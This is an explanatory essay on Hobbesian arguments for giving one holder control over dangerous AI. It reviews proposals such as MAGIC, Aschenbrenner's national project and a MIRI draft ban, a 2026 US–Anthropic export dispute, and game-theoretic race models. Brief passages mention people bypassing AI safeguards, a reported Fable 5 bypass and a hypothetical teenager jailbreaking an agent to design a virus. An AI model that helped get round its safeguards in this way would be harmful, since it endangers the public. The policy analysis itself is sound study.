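# Hobbesian Arguments for Concentrating Control over Dangerous AI

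## The argument and the ideas it takes from Hobbes

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that the most powerful AI systems are too dangerous for several rivals to build at once, and that a single company, government or international body should therefore control them. Their reasoning follows that of Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War. Hobbes claimed that people without a ruler strong enough to restrain them all would live in constant fear of one another, and that they would do well to trade most of their freedom for protection. In the AI version, developers take the place of people without a ruler, and a race to build stronger systems takes the place of war between them. *lev ai athan*, published in the newsletter theslowpanic, explicitly compares Hobbes's sovereign, who had a monopoly on violence, to an "AI Leviathan" that would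 have a monopoly on certain decisive capabilities, so that nobody else, human or machine, could use them to destroy the world.

### Hobbes's case for a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the state of nature, a condition in which people or powers have no common authority able to enforce peace among them. He first argues, in chapter 13, that everyone in this condition is vulnerable. People differ in strength and wit, but not enough to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. If one person could dominate all the rest, that person would win the fighting and become ruler. Because people are roughly equal, they all remain exposed to attack and hopeful of winning.

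Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight for gain when two of them want something that only one can have. Diffidence, his word for mutual distrust, makes them fight for safety. Glory makes them fight for reputation, often over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion.

Diffidence matters most for the AI argument, because it can produce a war among people who would rather be left alone. Hobbes's example is a man who has planted, sown or built something and must expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps his life as well. Some of his neighbours are content with what they have, but a few enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires". If the man only defends his own land, those few will in time grow too strong for him. His safest course is to subdue whomever he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could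 endanger him. Hobbes calls this anticipation and thinks it permissible, since the man's survival requires it. But the contented neighbours can reason about him in the same way. Weltman explains in *Nasty, Brutish, and Short* that even people with no wish to attack are a danger, because they cannot trust others to leave them alone and so must attack first.

Hobbes defines war as any period in which people are known to be willing to fight and nothing assures them of the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days, even if it isn't always raining. In such a period nobody farms, builds or sails, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. The definition covers an arms race in which no one has fired a shot, but it is easy to apply too broadly. Hurrying to release a product first does not by itself show that two companies are willing to fight,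 so anyone who describes AI development as a state of war has to show that it is worse than ordinary commercial rivalry.

Hobbes did not think that the whole world had ever lived like this at one time. As evidence for his account, he pointed to civil wars, to people locking their doors even where there are laws and officers, and to kings, who stand like gladiators with "their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another". But he added that because kings protect their subjects' industry, their constant hostility does not bring the misery that lawlessness brings to individuals. Hobbes therefore considered anarchy among states more bearable than anarchy among individuals, which is a problem for an argument about states and large companies.

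Scholars still disagree about what goes wrong in the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out three readings. On the first, people are shortsighted and neglect their long-term interests. On the second, they are rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by turning on the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. On the third, proud and spiteful people, perhaps only a few, spoil a peace that everyone else would keep. The remedy for AI depends on which reading is right. Better information might cure shortsightedness, and policing might control the reckless. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, however, the careful and clear-sighted ones need restraining as much as anyone else.

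Hobbes thinks that reason recommends an agreement to stop. People should be willing to give up their unlimited right to do whatever they judge necessary for survival, provided that others give it up too. In Part I, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he explains why such promises fail. Suppose that two enemies agree to disarm and one has to go first. That party cannot be sure that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without fear of some coercive power. Whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Hobbes concludes that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void. If a common power has the right and the force to compel both parties, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and the party who is to go first must do so.

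Hobbes allows this excuse only when the suspicion arises from something new, such as a fresh fact or sign that the other side will not perform. A fear that did not stop someone from making a promise cannot later release him from it. A developer that signed a pause knowing that rivals might cheat could not, on Hobbes's terms, abandon it because of that same general worry.

Hobbes sums up the point in chapter 17, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and he rejects two less drastic remedies. He argues that a small alliance gives no lasting security, because among small numbers a slight addition to one side decides the contest and so encourages an attack. Unity against a common enemy does not last either, since the allies' interests diverge once the enemy has gone. He concludes that everyone must confer their strength on one man or one assembly and accept its decisions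 about peace and safety as their own. Hobbes calls this common power the Leviathan, or sovereign, and it must hold enough force to make everyone keep the peace. He accepts that it can arise by agreement or by conquest, but insists that its powers stay undivided.

Hobbes holds that subjects must obey the sovereign only as long as it is able to protect them. "The end of obedience is protection", he writes in chapter 21, and he holds that nobody can sign away the right of self-defence. By the same reasoning, developers who gave up their own AI programs in exchange for safety could restart them once the holder of the monopoly could no longer keep them safe. The weak point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that if each subject judges whether the protection is adequate, people may never really have left the state of nature. A government that doubts the monopolist's protection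 would be making that judgment about its own survival, probably with poor information.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, held that a modern state is a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in its territory. The state holds this monopoly by deciding who may use force, so others may use it, but only as far as the state permits.

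### The six premises

To get from Hobbes to a single holder of powerful AI, the argument needs six premises.

1. Developers with no common superior are driven by mutual fear to race.
2. The technology favors attackers, or one failure is enough for catastrophe.
3. Nothing short of a common power will hold the developers back.
4. A single holder can take control without setting off the conflict that its control is supposed to prevent.
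5. Such a holder keeps the peace.
6. The holder is less dangerous than the anarchy it replaces.

Premise 1 applies Hobbes's idea of diffidence to AI developers instead of neighbours. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and finds that only money and physical limits constrain either. This is good evidence that there is no common superior, but weaker evidence that diffidence drives the races. Companies may be racing for profit or prestige, which are closer to Hobbes's competition and glory. A company that races for profit might slow down if a regulator changed what was profitable, but one that fears a rival's lead would be harder to influence this way.

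Premise 2 plays the same role as equality of vulnerability in Hobbes, explaining why nobody is safe while others hold the technology. Its first half concerns offense dominance, where attack is easier than defence and the threat comes from someone who means harm. Its second half concerns accidents, where a well-meaning developer loses control of its own system and that single failure could ruin everyone, including the developer. Someone could accept only one half, and which one they accepted would affect what they wanted from a sovereign, such as deterrence of attackers for the first or competent engineering for the second.

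*AI and Leviathan* (2023), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, illustrates premises 2 and 3 with an imaginary invention. Suppose that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Society could adapt, either by changing its customs so that people stop minding or by using defenses such as lead underwear and thicker walls. Or it could ban or regulate the glasses and build what the post calls an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people's eyewear and punish violators. Spontaneous agreement not to use the glasses would be unstable, because each person gains by using them even if everyone would prefer a world without them. The post treats AI as barely different from the glasses, but it does not conclude that a Leviathan is inevitable. It favors speeding up defensive technology to make adaptation easier, and it warns of an overbearing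 state if offensive capabilities spread faster than defenses. On that view, premise 2 depends partly on which technologies people choose to build.

Premise 3 restates Hobbes's claim that covenants fail without force to back them, and premise 5 corresponds to the protection that his subjects receive in return for obeying. Premise 6 has a direct precedent in his claim that the burdens of even the most oppressive government are hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. John Locke, writing a generation later, rejected that comparison. Because premise 6 compares two dangers, evidence that rival developers are dangerous cannot establish it without some estimate of how a sole holder would behave.

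Hobbes gives the least support to premise 4, and chapter 13 of *Leviathan* arguably counts against it. If prudent people strike first at any power great enough to endanger them, then everyone else has most reason to strike a developer or state that is about to gain sole control. Hobbes's subjects avoid this problem by submitting together, each on condition that the others submit too. Rival governments would have to do something similar, or one of them would have to gain control before the others could react.

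The conclusion needs all six premises, so finding each one plausible is not enough to make the conclusion probable. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power). This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are not really independent, since mutual fear makes voluntary restraint harder, which links premises 1 and 3.

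### An AI monopoly and an enforced ban

Premises 1 to 3 support restraint by a common power, but they leave open whether that power should have the technology itself. In an AI monopoly, only one holder may build or run the most powerful systems, while in an enforced ban, nobody may build them and some authority stops those who try. A ban concentrates only the power to stop others, which is a large power but a more familiar one than sole control of the technology.

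An AI monopoly is in effect an enforced ban with one exemption. The monopolist, or someone acting for it, has to detect and stop every other developer, just as the authority behind a ban would. Anything that makes a ban unenforceable, such as secret projects or a great power that refuses to take part, also makes a monopoly unenforceable, unless the holder's own AI gives it the means to enforce it. The exemption therefore needs its own justification. Its defenders could argue that advanced AI might bring medicine and wealth that a ban would forgo, and that only a very capable AI could catch a cheat in time or defeat one that had already succeeded. But the exemption creates the danger that premise 6 has to rule out, a party with a technology that nobody else can match. The authority behind a ban could abuse its powers of inspection and punishment, but it would not start with that advantage.

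The difference is easy to miss because writers on AI use the word "Leviathan" for several arrangements. The x-ray Leviathan in the post from FAI is close to an enforced ban, because its inspectors don't need to wear the glasses. Later in the same post, an "AI Leviathan" is a single worldwide authority that restores order through mass surveillance, and the post lists it and state collapse as two threats to liberal democracy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the phrase for a group of AI agents that pool their power to restrain other AIs. That proposal requires no monopoly over developers, and the paper notes that it would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined.

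### Frontier developers and their chips

Either arrangement applies to frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. This category is relative, because a system at the frontier one year may be within reach of many smaller groups a few years later. An authority therefore has to decide whether to restrain whoever is in the lead or anyone who passes a fixed level of danger. A common proxy for a fixed level is a compute threshold, a legal limit stated as the number of calculations used to train a model.

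Calculations make a workable proxy because of how models are trained. A developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its many billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic, so to finish in weeks or months, a frontier developer spreads the work over many thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. Few firms can supply those chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, largely in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The data centers are also hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

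The bottleneck in AI chips would give a Hobbesian sovereign a practical way to enforce its rules. An authority that could track chips from the factory, license their sale and inspect large data centers could stop a training run without watching every programmer. Without this bottleneck, it would have to police knowledge and ordinary computers, which would be far more intrusive and would probably fail.

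But the chip bottleneck limits the training of new systems much more than the spread of old ones, because a finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it needs far fewer chips to run it than its maker needed to produce it. Better methods also reduce the number of calculations that a given capability requires, so a threshold that catches every dangerous system today may miss some later. The few main suppliers operate in the United States or in places friendly to it, while China is building its own chip industry. To accept inspections, the Chinese government would have to trust a system in which its chief rival already controls the strongest means of enforcement.

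## Who argues for an AI monopoly, 2023 to 2026

Few people who want to concentrate control over AI mention Hobbes. Most start from the dangers of a race, the spread of weapons or the authority of the state, and they rarely defend all six premises. Samuel Hammond, an economist at FAI, does argue from Hobbes, but he wants to avoid an AI monopoly.

### Hammond's warning about an AI Leviathan

Hammond wrote the post about the x-ray glasses. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), also published by FAI, he reads Hobbes's case as one about negative externalities, the harms that one person's actions impose on others. The more technology lets each person do, the more often people get in one another's way. Where living side by side causes such harm, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He also thinks anarchy would not last, because small self-governing communities would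 be open to conquest and would have to merge with their neighbors.

Hammond therefore accepts much of premise 3, and premise 2 if offense spreads faster than defense. He also accepts premise 5, since his AI Leviathan restores order, but he rejects premise 6. He expects that governments will be tempted into totalitarian control if they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He wants liberal democracies to find a third way by using AI inside government and giving up functions that AI makes obsolete.

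Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso as evidence that better monitoring enlarges the state. They found that railroads and telegraphs helped the US federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by making distant officials easier to watch. Hammond doubts that AI will have the same effect everywhere, because constitutional rights restrict what the US government may monitor much more than they restrict private companies. He expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society, while stronger states might monopolize AI. In his earlier post for FAI, he values open-source models as a check on such a monopoly.

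### MAGIC, a single international developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an outright worldwide AI monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One international body would develop advanced AI, and its member states would forbid anyone else from developing it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

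The ban would begin with cloud companies, which rent out the computers that most AI developers use. Members would order these companies to block any training run above a compute threshold. The proposal suggests a threshold of 10^24 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of training. It also describes a two-level version, with audits above a lower threshold and a ban above a higher one. To keep the ban working as chips became cheaper, members would track AI chips in a directory. They would also deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

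MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its staff would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

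The proposal rests mainly on the accident half of premise 2. Hausenloy and colleagues fear that a system could become dangerous during training, so inspecting it afterwards would be too late. They conclude that someone must control development from the start, which is a version of premise 3. But this conclusion supports a ban as much as a monopoly. The Montreal Protocol, which they cite as a precedent, phased out ozone-depleting chemicals without giving anyone the sole right to make them. They also concede that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest a network of fewer than ten labs as an alternative.

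Hausenloy and colleagues offer little support for premise 4, because they set political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would impose national bans first and then build a treaty on them, but they don't explain why a rival would join instead of using the pause to catch up. They also assume premise 6. Their main safeguards are broad membership and shared benefits, yet for security reasons only a few people would take part in the most advanced research. Most members would have to trust those few, and the proposal contains no voting rules, courts or powers of removal to restrain them.

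### An American project and a coalition of democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for a monopoly led by one country. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. AI labs and cloud companies could join through defense contracts or a joint venture without being formally nationalized, but the project would become part of the national security state. Aschenbrenner thought that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not be in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

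He asserts premises 2 and 3, since he expects superintelligence to decide wars and does not trust private companies to restrain themselves. On premise 4, he hopes that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work and persuade China to accept a deal. On premise 6, he prefers a government with courts and a chain of command to a company answerable to its chief executive. That comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out other countries, which would live under a power whose courts and elections were not theirs.

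Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a looser arrangement in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The plan would concentrate power in the coalition, but it does not call for a single developer, so the race described in premise 1 could continue among the coalition's companies.

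Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want one side to win the race and offer the losers a share of the benefits. Their plans depend heavily on premise 4, because a rival that expected to lose might sabotage the leader's data centers before the lead became decisive. Both also rely on democratic institutions to satisfy premise 6, so those institutions would have to survive the power that AI would give to whoever ran them.

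### A ban led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reject Amodei's approach, which they classify as racing ahead while slowing opponents. Their draft agreement would instead impose an enforced ban on superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI.

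The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other countries could later join. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and those above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions against violators and go as far as disrupting a project themselves.

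The draft would also restrict research, so that better methods do not undermine the thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level at which monitoring starts. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. This would seriously restrict science, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

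Scher and colleagues assert the first three premises firmly. They say developers who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem, and they expect AI to help create weapons, perhaps biological ones, that are cheap to use and too hard to defend against. They also insist that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

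But they reject the case for a sole holder. They warn that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. Their draft includes a joint development project only as a possible condition for lifting the ban, alongside strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe. They concede that the inspections could help an authoritarian government, though they think the present course is more dangerous.

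The ban would put most countries under a common power, but its two leaders, China and the United States, would have no power above them. Each would verify the other's compliance, and neither could force the other to obey without risking war. Hobbes would probably say the two remained in the state of nature. Good inspections might still remove enough suspicion to make the promise worth keeping, though Hobbes was less hopeful about covenants.

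MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also appeals to the state's monopoly on violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He is closer to Weber than to those who want a single developer, because a state can use that monopoly to stop everyone, including itself, from building a technology.

### AI as a weapon that no company may control

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted a domestic version of the argument. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government retaliated by blacklisting the company. The Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models,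 Axios reports*. If strictly enforced, the label could have cut Anthropic off from suppliers and partners such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

The economics writer Noah Smith took the government's side on the underlying question in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state cannot make laws or protect the public if a private group can defeat it by force. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. A company that demands full control over such a system is therefore asking for something like a private nuclear arsenal, which no state will tolerate. Smith doesn't name Hobbes or Weber, but his argument relies on the state's monopoly on force, and he warns that without it a few AI executives could become warlords.

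Smith draws on Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. Thompson thinks Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about military use to elected officials, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He concedes that current models do not rival the US military, so his conclusion depends on AI becoming far more powerful.

Even if AI does, this argument supports something weaker than an AI monopoly. Private companies already make fighter jets without weakening the state's monopoly on force. Every government could also make this argument. If the United States, China and several others each took control of the AI companies on their own territory, the result would be several national monopolies with no authority above them, and premise 1 would apply to them as it did to the companies.

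Smith also fears what individuals could do with AI. He imagines an angry teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards, has it design a lethal virus and gets a laboratory to post him a sample. The scenario resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which a technology lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. Smith compares AI agents to both tanks and cars. The law bars private citizens from owning working tanks but lets them drive cars, which can also kill crowds, because the economy depends on them. If AI agents are more like cars, licences and monitoring would make more sense than a single owner.

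Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, agrees that private companies probably should not set policy limits on the military, but he objects to how the government responded. It could have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead, it threatened to use a power meant for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, which showed every other firm that the government might ruin it for refusing terms. His complaint is relevant to premise 6 because it concerns how the holder of a monopoly on force treats those who depend on it. Smith shares much of Ball's distaste for the administration's conduct but still advises AI companies to submit.

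Some people went further and discussed nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, warned that it would follow if Silicon Valley took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. He was predicting nationalization more than proposing it. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argued against it. State ownership would settle who gives the orders inside a company but would do nothing about foreign rivals.

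The proposals differ most in who would hold the systems and in how anyone would come to hold them:

| Proposal | Who holds the systems | What is monopolized | How the monopoly is gained | How it is enforced | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | One international consortium | Training above about 10^24 FLOP | National bans, then a treaty | Limits on cloud companies, chip tracking, export controls | No date given |
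| Aschenbrenner | A US project joining government and companies | Development of superintelligence | A lead over China | Strict security, later limits on the spread of AI | No date given |
| Amodei | Companies in a coalition of democracies | A decisive lead, with no sole developer | Fast development while denying chips to rivals | Export controls, military superiority, offers to share benefits | No date given; the coalition widens |
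| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Nobody | The power to stop development | A deal led by the United States and China | Chip and research monitoring, sanctions, disruption of projects | When superintelligence can be built safely |
| Smith, in Noahpinion | Companies or the state, with the state in control | Final authority over weapon-like AI | The state's existing power | Law and, if needed, seizure of control | No date given |

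### The June 2026 directive

Three months after the Pentagon's decision, the US government took two frontier models out of use without owning them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking. On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

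The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the copy Reuters saw. Anthropic said it had received no specific details but believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, which would mean that officials reversed their judgment within days.

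*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called the order the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. Its legal basis was uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. But these laws govern exports, and Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the models stay on American servers while users abroad reach them over the internet. Whether such access counts as an export remains disputed.

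Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 he let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) adds that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. S&P Global (2026) later described the reversal as partial, although both Anthropic and Lutnick had announced that the models were cleared.

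The episode shows how far a government can control frontier AI through the companies that run it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which received no such order, agreed to a government request to release its next models first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The government acted as Weber's state does, by deciding who may use a dangerous capability, but it did not claim sole use of the technology or stop anyone from training new models.

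The episode also raises some doubt about premise 6. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. According to S&P Global, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

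Foreign governments had more reason to worry. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that countries without a frontier developer now have a strong reason to build their own AI, though few can afford to train frontier models. This counts against premise 4, because even a brief and partial use of American control encouraged other countries to escape it.

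They also have an alternative in open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced one, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that it broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this gap as real but narrowing. Lutnick could suspend Fable 5 with a letter because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled, but no government can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

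## Is competition among AI developers a state of nature?

Lutnick's letter does not fit premise 1 well, because a company clearly has a superior if an official can suspend its product overnight. Companies and states meet Hobbes's conditions (no common power, equal vulnerability, and mutual distrust) to such different degrees that premise 1 could be true of one group and false of the other.

### Companies under a government that holds back

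If one American AI company sabotaged another's data center, the victim could call the police and sue. This legal protection gives companies little reason to strike first, which removes the main motive for a Hobbesian war. Companies also lack the rough equality that Hobbes described, since a startup cannot destroy Google by a secret plot. And nobody would invest heavily in a state of nature, where a rival could seize the property, yet Ferguson writes of capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years.

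The main thing companies lack is a rule against reckless development. Hobbes allowed for such gaps. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that subjects may do as they think best wherever the sovereign has made no law. Ferguson describes how much the US government had left unregulated by June 2026. In March, the White House had told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of $10 million, less than a top lab pays a senior researcher. An order that Trump signed on June 2 merely asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. By contrast, every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

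So companies can race each other into danger without being in a state of nature. The obvious remedy is legislation by their existing government, which doesn't require giving the technology to a single holder. But Trump had postponed an earlier version of the June order because he thought it might hinder America's lead over China. Fear of a foreign rival is partly why the domestic race goes unregulated, so the truth of premise 1 depends largely on whether it holds for states.

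### States and Beitz's objections

Governments have no superior, but Hobbes thought their rivalry bearable because it left their subjects' industry intact. AI could change that if one state's attack or accident might ruin everyone's industry, as a nuclear war might. The danger would then come from the technology, as described in premise 2, and not just from the lack of a world government.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the political philosopher Charles Beitz argued that the comparison between states and individuals works only if four conditions hold: states are the only important actors, they are roughly equal in power, they can run their internal affairs independently of one another, and they have no good reason to expect others to follow rules that nobody enforces. He thought that none of the four held.

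His objections apply unevenly to AI. States are not the only actors, since private companies build most frontier systems and a Dutch firm controls a machine that both superpowers want. Power is also very unequal, because most countries could not train a frontier model. The United States and China, however, are much closer to equals than most pairs of countries. They depend on each other through trade and the supply of chips, but the United States uses that dependence against China through export controls, which gives China a reason to end it. Ferguson points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic arms and ban some nuclear tests without anyone to enforce the agreements. But such promises are hardest to trust when one secret violation could decide the contest, as many people expect it could with superintelligence.

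Beitz was mainly answering the claim that morality has no place between states, so he did not need to show that arms races are harmless. Given his objections, premise 1 is still a reasonable description of the relationship between the United States and China, but it describes the world as a whole poorly.

### Two games with different remedies

Even between two governments with no authority above them, the remedy depends on which outcome each side most prefers. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019), an undergraduate thesis on Hobbes and machine learning, gives simple payoffs for two games that fit the problem. In the versions below, each side either holds back or races. Each cell gives the payoff to the side choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival, and higher numbers are better.

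| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If an outside authority penalized racing by more than one point, each side would do better to hold back. Hobbes gives the sovereign the job of imposing such penalties.

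The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Here, a developer does best to hold back if its rival does, and to race otherwise. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Inspections or a record of kept promises might raise p that far without anyone to punish cheating.

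Long cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who thinks the stag hunt captures the problem of the social contract better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Long also recalls David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Hume's point applies to AI developers if restraint works only when all of them hold back. If each is independently 90% likely to do so, a developer with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival will hold back. A developer with seven rivals can be only 48% confident that all of them will, which is too low to justify restraint under the payoffs above. Assurance could therefore work between two governments and still fail among eight labs.

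The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both describe a single encounter, and repeated dealings can make cooperation easier. Which game developers are in depends on whether they would rather win alone than see everyone stop. A developer that expects to build its system safely and keep the benefits is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that fears being killed by its own system is probably in a stag hunt. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a developer is in. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks to six standard games, and it matched each risk to three of them on average. They had told the model to include every plausible match, so the average overstates the ambiguity. Still, anyone who calls AI competition a prisoner's dilemma without argument is assuming the answer that favors a sovereign.

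### How rivalry affects safety

The two tables only let developers race or hold back, but real developers can cut safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of how much they choose to cut, which works as follows.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
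2. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

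Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which grows with the number of teams n and their enmity e.

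If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety when the second team is close behind. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
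| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk in every version of the model, and the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The effect of adding teams varies. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win. For example, with μ at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both skill and enmity matter little.

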